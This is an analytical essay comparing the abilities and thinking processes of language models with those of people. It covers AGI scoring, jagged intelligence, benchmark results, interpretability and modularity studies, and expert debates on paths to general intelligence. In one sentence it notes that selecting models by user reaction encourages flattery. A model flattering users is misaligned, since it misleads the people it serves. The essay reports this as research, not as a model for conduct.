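Even in people, a general factor needn't reflect a single underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations between tests also arise if each test draws on a random selection of many small, independent abilities. Factor analysis also relies on correlations, so it can detect only abilities that vary within the sample. It will miss any ability that every model in the sample completely lacks.

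### Scoring models ability by ability

To find abilities that all models lack, researchers have to compare models with people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), using tasks based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They left out physical abilities and scored each of ten broad abilities out of 10.

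| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2 | 4 |
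| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which shape matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

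GPT-5 scored highest in the areas where training text is most plentiful. It scored zero for storing memories because a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Both models earned retrieval points only for fluency, and none for avoiding invented facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with "capability contortions", such as using a very long context in place of long-term memory or a search engine in place of reliable recall. They think the long context will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

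The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because at least one of its scores is zero. The choice of abilities matters too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds on the same theory but gives half the marks for generality to sensing and movement, so a perfect reasoner without a body could score at most 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

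Parts of that profile occur in people. In 1953, surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. Few would say that the operation gave him a different kind of intelligence. But he had learned about the world in the ordinary way before the operation, and he still saw and moved like anyone else.

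The scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used these scores in November. Later models are certainly better at several of the ten abilities, including reasoning about new puzzles, where scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen sharply.

### Jagged intelligence

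Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that AI has jagged intelligence. Models are good at some things and bad at others, and one skill doesn't predict similar skills in AI the way it often does in people. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this, and some subtracted the five small kiwis.

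Children make a similar mistake. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told a group of primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked them the captain's age. Most of the pupils combined the numbers to get an answer. The difference, if any, is that a child who does this is usually weak at other mathematics too, whereas the models could solve much harder problems.

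Mitchell also distrusts right answers as evidence of ability. She describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones often included a ruler. Tests designed for people also rely on the person taking them not having memorised large parts of the internet. A bar exam might therefore predict how well a human candidate will practise law, but not how well a model will.

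Her view can be true even though the factor analyses found that models that do well on one benchmark do well on the rest. Those analyses compare models with each other, while jaggedness is how unevenly a single model performs across tasks. If every model were excellent at algebra and poor at counting mugs in a photograph, one model could still be the best at both.

### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a new benchmark that shows both patterns. It has 136 simple questions and three variants of each, 544 in all. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right.

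The researchers put every question to each model six times. If a model was right $c$ times, the chance that four of those six attempts, picked at random, were all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is 1 if all six answers were right, but only 1/3 if five were. Multiplying the results for the four versions of a question gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
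|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 right only 86% of the time on average. That drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right about 59% of the time, but it did so 85.8% of the time. This is close to the 88% expected of a model that is either always right or always wrong on a given question. Most of Neon's failures were therefore on questions it kept failing, although across all 18 models about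 half of the shortfall came from inconsistent answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first in all four groups of questions, which is consistent with a general factor. But all 18 models were less reliable on vision than on mathematics and symbols, and mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its reliability fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbols but by only 3 on vision.

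A model that failed one version of a question was also not much more likely to fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 right only 3 points more often than it would have if its failures on the four versions were unrelated. This supports Mitchell, because a model that lacked a skill should have failed all four. But different models tended to fail the same version. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, while the models had hardly any trouble with the other three variants.

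People and the models found different questions hard. People did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%), while the models' accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics and symbols to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

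The questions are also only relatively easy for people. Individual people answered the final exam's questions correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on one try, even though two rounds of selection had both favoured people. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each of four versions would get all four right only 68% of the time if the errors were independent. The exam is good evidence that models and people have different weak spots, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent.

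### Whether missing data explains the gaps

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute jaggedness to gaps in the training data. Text records what people end up writing, but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to try something else. In late 2025 the researchers asked leading models to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but often set up impossible positions. Claude Code had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

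Mineault and colleagues also compared how success falls off on longer tasks. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would be $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, while for people it is 0.04. A ratio below 0.32 means that the risk of failure declines as the work goes on, which they attribute partly to people noticing and repairing their errors. Over the same period, the length of task that models finish half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but their ratio did not move closer to that of people.

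The human figure may instead come from pooling experts with people who struggle. Those who struggle drop out early, so the risk appears to fall even if nobody fixes any mistakes. It is also unclear whether models need records of human thinking, since much of their recent progress in mathematics and coding came from rewards for answers that passed automatic checks.

### Seven proposed differences in process

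All of this evidence concerns what models get right and wrong. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argue that the processes behind the answers also differ between people and models, at seven stages.

| Fault line | What people rely on | What models rely on, according to the three |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Senses, bodies and other people | Text |
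| Parsing | Perception of a whole situation | Text cut mechanically into tokens |
| Experience | Remembered events, an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | No aims of their own |
| Causality | Causal models and "what if" reasoning | Surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Doubt, error checking, the option of not judging | Nothing: they must always produce an output |
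| Value | Identity, morality and real stakes | Probabilities of words |

Some of these differences are hard to dispute. A model has no childhood to remember, and nothing happens to it if its advice is bad. Many models now take in images and sound, but the paper treats this as second-hand perception because the model doesn't explore its surroundings with a body. The case for a difference in parsing is weaker. Cutting text into tokens is mechanical, but it is only the first step, and it would be fairer to compare it with what happens in the eye than with a person's full grasp of a scene.

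Models check themselves unreliably, but they do have internal signals they can use to do it. The familiarity signals inside Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced whether those models declined to answer or invented an answer. The three therefore make too strong a claim about metacognition when they say that a model's "I'm not sure" doesn't reflect any internal signal of confidence.

The paper's most sweeping claim is that models have no means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. It argues that generating text is a random walk on a graph, in which each step leads to another word with some probability. That description is accurate, but it leaves out how the network arrives at the probabilities. One could also describe a chess player's games as a random walk from position to position, which would leave out how the player chooses moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$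 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. No network could store a separate list of probabilities for each, so it has to compute them, and the computation might well involve a model of the world.

Several experiments have looked for such models of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet probes could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. In 2025 Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model activated a representation of Texas before it answered "Austin". When the team replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Truth probes and the experiments with implanted false facts also suggest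 that models hold beliefs, in the limited sense that they act on the same claims across many kinds of question.

These internal models can be poor. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. People's mental maps are faulty too. Reno, in Nevada, is further west than San Diego, on the Californian coast, but many Americans think it is further east because Nevada lies east of California. But a taxi driver would cope with a closed street. The evidence contradicts the claim that models have no internal picture of the world, but it is consistent with the view that their picture is patchier than ours.

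### Evidence that models work like people

The human brain handles different kinds of thinking in partly separate networks. One deals with language, another with formal problems such as arithmetic and computer code, a third with other people's minds and a fourth with physical objects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

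They used 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward step) they computed

$$\text{importance} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activity on each problem and the gradient measures how strongly the model's answer depends on that neuron. They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.1% at most, so even unrelated tasks shared some machinery.

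The researchers then replaced the activity of the neurons most important for one task with activity from the alternative problem and tested the model on other tasks.

| Source of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
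| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left reasoning almost intact. This fits poorly with the claim by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors that models automate language and not cognition. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, none of which it could do. Brains might have become modular to save energy, but training doesn't penalise a model for using more neurons. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that modularity may help any system that must solve many kinds of problem without one skill interfering with another.

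The match with the brain is looser than it sounds. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so the researchers assigned them to brain networks based on what each network generally does. Two systems can also divide their work in the same way but do each part differently.

Human-like errors are another kind of evidence. People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Familiar content can also help. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Few succeed when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when it is about who is old enough to drink beer.

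In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind found that large language models also judged arguments partly by whether their conclusions were believable, and did better on card puzzles with realistic rules. People and models might both lean on what they know when reasoning, or the models might have picked up the errors from text written by people who make them. The models' near-perfect scores on logical deduction in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they may have become less like people in this respect since then, though that exam didn't test cases where a conclusion's believability conflicts with the argument's validity.

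The most ambitious argument that language models resemble people rests on Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. Its predictions also remained accurate when the cover story changed, such as when a gambling task involved magic carpets instead of spaceships.

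Critics replied that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A. People would have chosen A, but Centaur often kept picking the answers that the original tasks called for. Centaur seems to have learned much about what people do in psychology experiments without acquiring the limits that produce that behaviour.

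Models and people can also be compared by how much time or text they need to solve a problem. In 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda, who also co-authored the paper by Han and colleagues, reported with others that reasoning models write more before answering problems that take people longer. This comparison covers more than the answers, but a problem with more steps should take longer by almost any method.

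### What answers and hardware can't settle

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can explain any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) apply these levels to language models and point out that we understand the machinery very well but often can't tell what procedure a trained network has learned.

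A model that is competent at a task need not do it the way people do, which is the converse of Millière and Rathkopf's point about addition. Lindsey's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. A person would give the same answer and explanation, but the model had used a different method.

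A correct answer can come from a different ability than the one being tested. In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. When Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answers, Hans failed, because he had been watching people's posture to see when to stop. Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recommends adapting the methods that psychologists developed for animals and babies to what she calls the "alien intelligence" of AI. Such controls matter for language models too. Lappin reports that GPT-4o's judgements of how natural a sentence sounds correlated with people's at 0.89, and that a difference between the two appeared only when the experimenters added pictures.

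Failed tests also need careful interpretation. One false-belief test uses a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. Ullman took this as a sign that such models probably don't understand other minds. But Keller and Eisenmann cite later work by Pi and colleagues, in which many of the errors disappeared when the models were told what people can see through a transparent bag. Those errors apparently came from a failure to infer that the person could see the popcorn, rather than from an inability to represent beliefs.

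Different hardware can carry out the same procedure. The same chess program can run on very different chips, and bats and dolphins both find prey by echo, although they evolved the skill separately and make the sounds with different organs. Even a drastic change to a brain can leave its abilities largely intact. Han and colleagues mention people who had a whole hemisphere removed in early childhood to treat epilepsy and went on to think almost normally.

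A simple training goal is also a poor guide to how a model works. Keller and Eisenmann argue that learning by predicting text does not mean a model can only repeat memorised patterns. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it produced brains that can do geometry. To find out whether a model and a person use the same procedure, researchers have to alter the problem or the network and see whether both change in the same way. Han and colleagues suggest looking next for two other features of brains, the grid-like codes that people use for abstract relationships and periods early in training when a skill is easiest to learn.

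## What the differences mean for reaching general intelligence

Researchers who agree that language models differ from people still disagree about whether the models can reach general intelligence. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform well across the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Some researchers expect the models to reach much the same abilities by a different route, while others think that learning from text leaves out something essential. Many people at AI companies see the remaining gaps as ordinary defects that more training will close, and some writers doubt that general intelligence is a single endpoint. Results from 2026 have tested some of these views' predictions.

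### Ghosts, animals and planes

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) suggests that language models may be to animals what planes are to birds. A plane flies without flapping its wings. He calls the models ghosts because training distils them from documents that people wrote. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still change the world.

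In *The space of minds*, Karpathy traces the difference to what shaped each kind of intelligence. Evolution favoured animals that survived among rivals, and an animal that failed at any one of many tasks could die. Pretraining favours imitating whatever text comes next. Later training favours working out what a task rewards, and companies also choose between versions of a model by how users respond, which encourages flattery. Failing at one task, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", doesn't eliminate a model, so the gap can persist.

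This explains both jagged abilities and sycophancy, but it makes animals sound more general than they are. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to its nest with its bill. If someone removes the egg partway through, the goose often finishes the movement anyway. Evolution, like model training, leaves gaps where it seldom tests an ability, and the two differ mainly in what they test.

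Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy" version of evolution, since both give a network a starting point. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour, so it must inherit most of that skill. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself, because the genome is too small. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection, so genes can't set the connections one by one.

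Karpathy replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds general procedures, such as learning a pattern from examples in the context. He thinks the facts may hold the procedures back. When he wrote nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot, he used his own routine to keep eight processors in step, but coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard tool. He would like to strip out most of the stored facts and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters, which would detect when it needed a fact and look it up. In his view, people's poor memory forces them to find general patterns. The essayist Gwern similarly suggests that brains generalise well partly because they memorise so little.

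Knowledge can get in people's way. In 1942 Abraham Luchins had people measure out water with three jars. After several problems that needed the same long method, most people kept using it on problems with a much shorter solution. Merim Bilalić and colleagues found something similar in chess in 2008, when a familiar checkmate kept good players from seeing a quicker one. But the familiar checkmate misled the strongest players least, even though they presumably knew the most chess.

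Newer models reason better than older models of the same size without storing more facts, but that doesn't show that removing facts would improve reasoning. To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same reasoning problems, keep most facts out of one model's training data, and give both models some problems that have no familiar solution.

### What prediction may leave out

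Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many language-model researchers think their work follows this advice. According to Karpathy, Sutton disagrees because the models depend on human text, which is finite and carries human biases. He prefers Alan Turing's idea of a "child machine" that learns from its own experience, driven partly by curiosity, and never stops learning. AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, beat AlphaGo, whose training began with them.

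Karpathy answers that Go is a small, closed world compared with reality, and that animals don't start from scratch either. Sutton also has an objection that doesn't depend on Go. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Office workers pick up a new program in a few days without such environments, and children learn language from a tiny fraction of the words that models get.

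Yann LeCun thinks large language models lack a good model of the physical world. In 2022 he proposed a system that would predict an abstract summary of what happens next and use its predictions to plan. He considers it a waste to try to predict every detail, since some details, such as how each leaf will move in a video of a windy street, are unpredictable. A useful summary of that video would include an approaching car but leave out the movement of the leaves.

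LeCun has also argued that errors must pile up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, and nothing later can bring it back, then an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-e)^n$$

A paper of about 110 pages has roughly 75,000 tokens. For an even chance of getting it all right, the chance of an error at each token, $e$, would have to be below about one in 108,000. But a model can check a draft and rewrite it, so the weak point in LeCun's formula is its assumption that a model can't recover from an error. Mineault and colleagues found that the risk of failure falls during long tasks, which is consistent with recovery, although they attribute most of the recent growth in the length of tasks models can complete to fewer errors per step. Even if the formula held exactly, it would set no fixed limit,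 because halving $e$ roughly doubles the length a model can manage.

### Ordinary defects, or no single destination

Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he still held a view he had written down in 2017. He thinks clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement. Early language models learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds. They began to generalise when developers trained them on text from across the web. As companies extend reinforcement learning from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, Amodei expects it to follow the same course.

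Amodei admitted that people learn from far less data, and called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. He was 90% confident that within ten years there would be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and had a hunch that it would take only one to three. His main doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. He sells language models, so he has an interest in these predictions being right, but they are specific enough to test.

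The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, questions the picture of AI gradually filling a circle that stands for human ability. It describes drawings by the data scientist Colin Fraser, who first drew AI as a spiky star. As models improve, the spikes grow longer but the gaps remain. Fraser then redrew the human circle as a star too. People are good at reading faces and handling objects but bad at probability and mental arithmetic, and their abilities look complete mainly because people chose which abilities to count.

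The second drawing illustrates a fair point about definitions, that a system with different strengths from ours might be as general as we are and still never match us at everything. But an employer can sensibly ask whether a system could do everything a human colleague does, and that question has an answer even if human ability is an arbitrary standard. In the first drawing, Fraser predicts that the gaps will last.

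### Whether so much knowledge should have led to discoveries

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised almost everything people had written had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reported that Patel still hadn't received a good answer.

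Nobody has ever memorised that much, so Patel was guessing about what such a person would do. People do miss connections that are already in print. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow in the fingers and toes. The fish oil papers reported that the oil makes blood less viscous, and the Raynaud's papers reported that patients' blood tends to be more viscous, but the two sets hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit.

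A model would also have to recall both facts at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored. If recalling one fact doesn't help with the other, it would recall both only about 40% of the time. A million facts also form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all useless, so checking every pair at a cent each would cost $5 billion.

Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, offered two explanations for the lack of discoveries by language models. A model's weights are frozen, so it resembles a person who can't form new memories, and Gwern knew of nobody with that condition who had produced a major new idea. A model also thinks only when somebody gives it a task, whereas people's minds wander. Gwern proposed a program that repeatedly draws two facts at random, has one model look for a connection and another criticise it, and saves the best results. This daydreaming might raise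 costs about twentyfold.

The discoveries arrived anyway, most clearly in mathematics. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks, the blocks into smaller blocks, and so on, which reduces the work to about

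$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that researchers later brought the exponent down to just above 2.37, and that many hoped it would reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by an unnamed internal model, that lowered it to 9/4. On 24 November it released a 111-page paper proving that no method can do better. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) places the paper in a collection of AI-generated mathematics that also includes results on the Kakeya problem, the question of how small a shape can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction.

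For million-by-million matrices, ignoring constant factors, the new exponent means about $10^{13.5}$ operations, compared with about $10^{14.2}$ for the old one. An exponent of 2 would have required $10^{12}$. The model improved on decades of human work and refuted a conjecture that many experts believed, which would have been hard to do by repeating the opinions in its training text.

Amodei's view holds up well on this test. He told Patel in 2023 that models knew enough but weren't yet skilled enough to put the pieces together. However, he expected knowledge to help most in biology, where he thought discoveries depend on knowing many facts, and less in physics, where you have to think up a formula. The clearest successes have instead come in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, which fits his later distinction between work that can be checked and work that can't.

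Gwern's argument about frozen weights needs revising. Unless OpenAI's model changed its weights as it worked, a system can produce a major result without forming lasting new memories, perhaps because it can write down each step and read it again. The argument about wandering minds holds up better, since people had been asking about the matrix exponent for decades, whereas Patel's imaginary doctor notices a cure that nobody had asked for.

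The same paper contains a result that shows the difference between solving a problem and noticing that the result is important. While proving its main theorem, the model showed that any circuit of simple logic gates that checks whether every item in a list is different must grow faster than the list. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the size of the input. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI realised how important this was until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

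People overlook the significance of their own results too. In 1972 the mathematician Hugh Montgomery told the physicist Freeman Dyson about a formula he had found for the spacing of certain numbers connected with primes. Dyson recognised it at once from the physics of atomic nuclei, which Montgomery hadn't known about. A model trained on most of the world's physics and mathematics should be better at spotting such links, so missing one counts more against the model than against Montgomery.

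Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, accepts that models can produce new knowledge by combining existing ideas, but thinks they may be unable to form radically new concepts. The matrix proof can't settle this yet. If mathematicians start using its ideas on unrelated problems, that would count against Masley's doubt and also against Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that language models do more than accumulate separate capabilities, like a large collection of calculators. The proof already uses a result about lists to prove one about matrices, which looks more like a mathematician's work than a calculator's.

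The results are weaker evidence about Sutton's and LeCun's views. Training that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems is much closer than text prediction to Sutton's learning from experience. If OpenAI's model learned this way, he could argue that it succeeded mainly through trial and error. He would still have to explain why starting from human text didn't stop the model from going beyond what people knew. The results are a bigger problem for LeCun's argument about errors, because the proof is about as long as the 75,000-token answer in the calculation above.

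### Learning an unfamiliar task

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

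The numerator measures how far a task departs from what the system has already encountered. If two players with negligible prior knowledge reach the same skill level at a new game, one after 10 hours and the other after 10,000, then under the formula the first is 1,000 times as intelligent at that game.

A language model's score on Chollet's formula depends heavily on how we count pretraining. If 15 trillion tokens of text count as experience, the denominator is so large that no model could score well. If we instead treat pretraining as the model's version of evolution, as Karpathy suggests, and leave out human evolution too, then mainly the practice on the new task counts. The formula includes both inherited knowledge and experience, but nobody knows how to measure either in the same units for a brain and a model.

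Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to avoid the problem by using tasks that are new to everyone and need little prior knowledge. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Early scores were typically 20% to 30% for language models and about 80% for people, according to Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast site. ARC-AGI-3, the third version, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

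When the ARC Prize Foundation launched these games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
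|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3 preview: 76% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Leading models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%; Claude Fable 5.2: 79% (November 2026) |

Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same, so the extra 30 points over the standard setup came from the software and settings around it. The higher score is relevant to a customer, who buys the whole system. But the standard setup is a better test of whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar situation, because nobody can adapt the software in advance to a situation they haven't foreseen.

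These scores seriously weaken the prediction that the gaps will last. The Algorithmic Bridge cited the second and third versions of ARC as tests that models struggled with despite their other successes, and within a year models were doing well on both. The scores support Amodei's position most. They also give some support to Mineault and colleagues, who argue that progress is fastest where developers have a test to aim at. Performance on the games that models play best may therefore be a poor guide to performance on equally simple tasks that nobody has made into a benchmark, and the best models still fail some easy questions about pictures.

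If developers had their models practise on thousands of similar games, that practice belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure, and the 70% score would be less impressive than it looks. But most adults have also had practice, from playing other computer games.

The results also support part of the claim that text prediction lacks something essential. GPT-4o had far more pretraining than earlier models and still did badly at the original puzzles. Scores rose sharply with o3, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. So text prediction wasn't enough for these puzzles, but it was wrong to conclude that language models were a dead end, because developers added the missing part to a language model instead of starting again.

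### Learning that lasts

A model loses whatever it works out about a game when its context is cleared. Continual learning means that a system retains what it learns during use, as people do. Karpathy compares the context to what someone has in mind during the day. He suggests that the brain turns part of this into lasting changes in its connections during sleep, but models have no such stage.

Amodei's first reply to Patel was that models may not need months to learn a job. A new programmer might take six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. He asked when an AI would be as useful to him as a human video editor who had worked with him for six months, and Amodei guessed one to three years.

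A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which a person reading 240 words a minute would finish in about 52 hours. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, or 19 million tokens at the same rate. Patel puts the temporary storage for a Llama 3 model at 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes and six months' worth would need about 6 terabytes. Amodei considers this an engineering problem. But these estimates count only words, and a video editor also learns from watching which cuts the boss rejects.

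Patel also pointed out that this storage is about 35 million times larger, per token, than the share of the weights available for each token of training text. The comparison overstates how much more a model takes in from its context than from its training text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while 320 kilobytes is over 2 million bits. Most of the storage must hold the results of processing the text, which make the text easy to use but add no information about what it contained.

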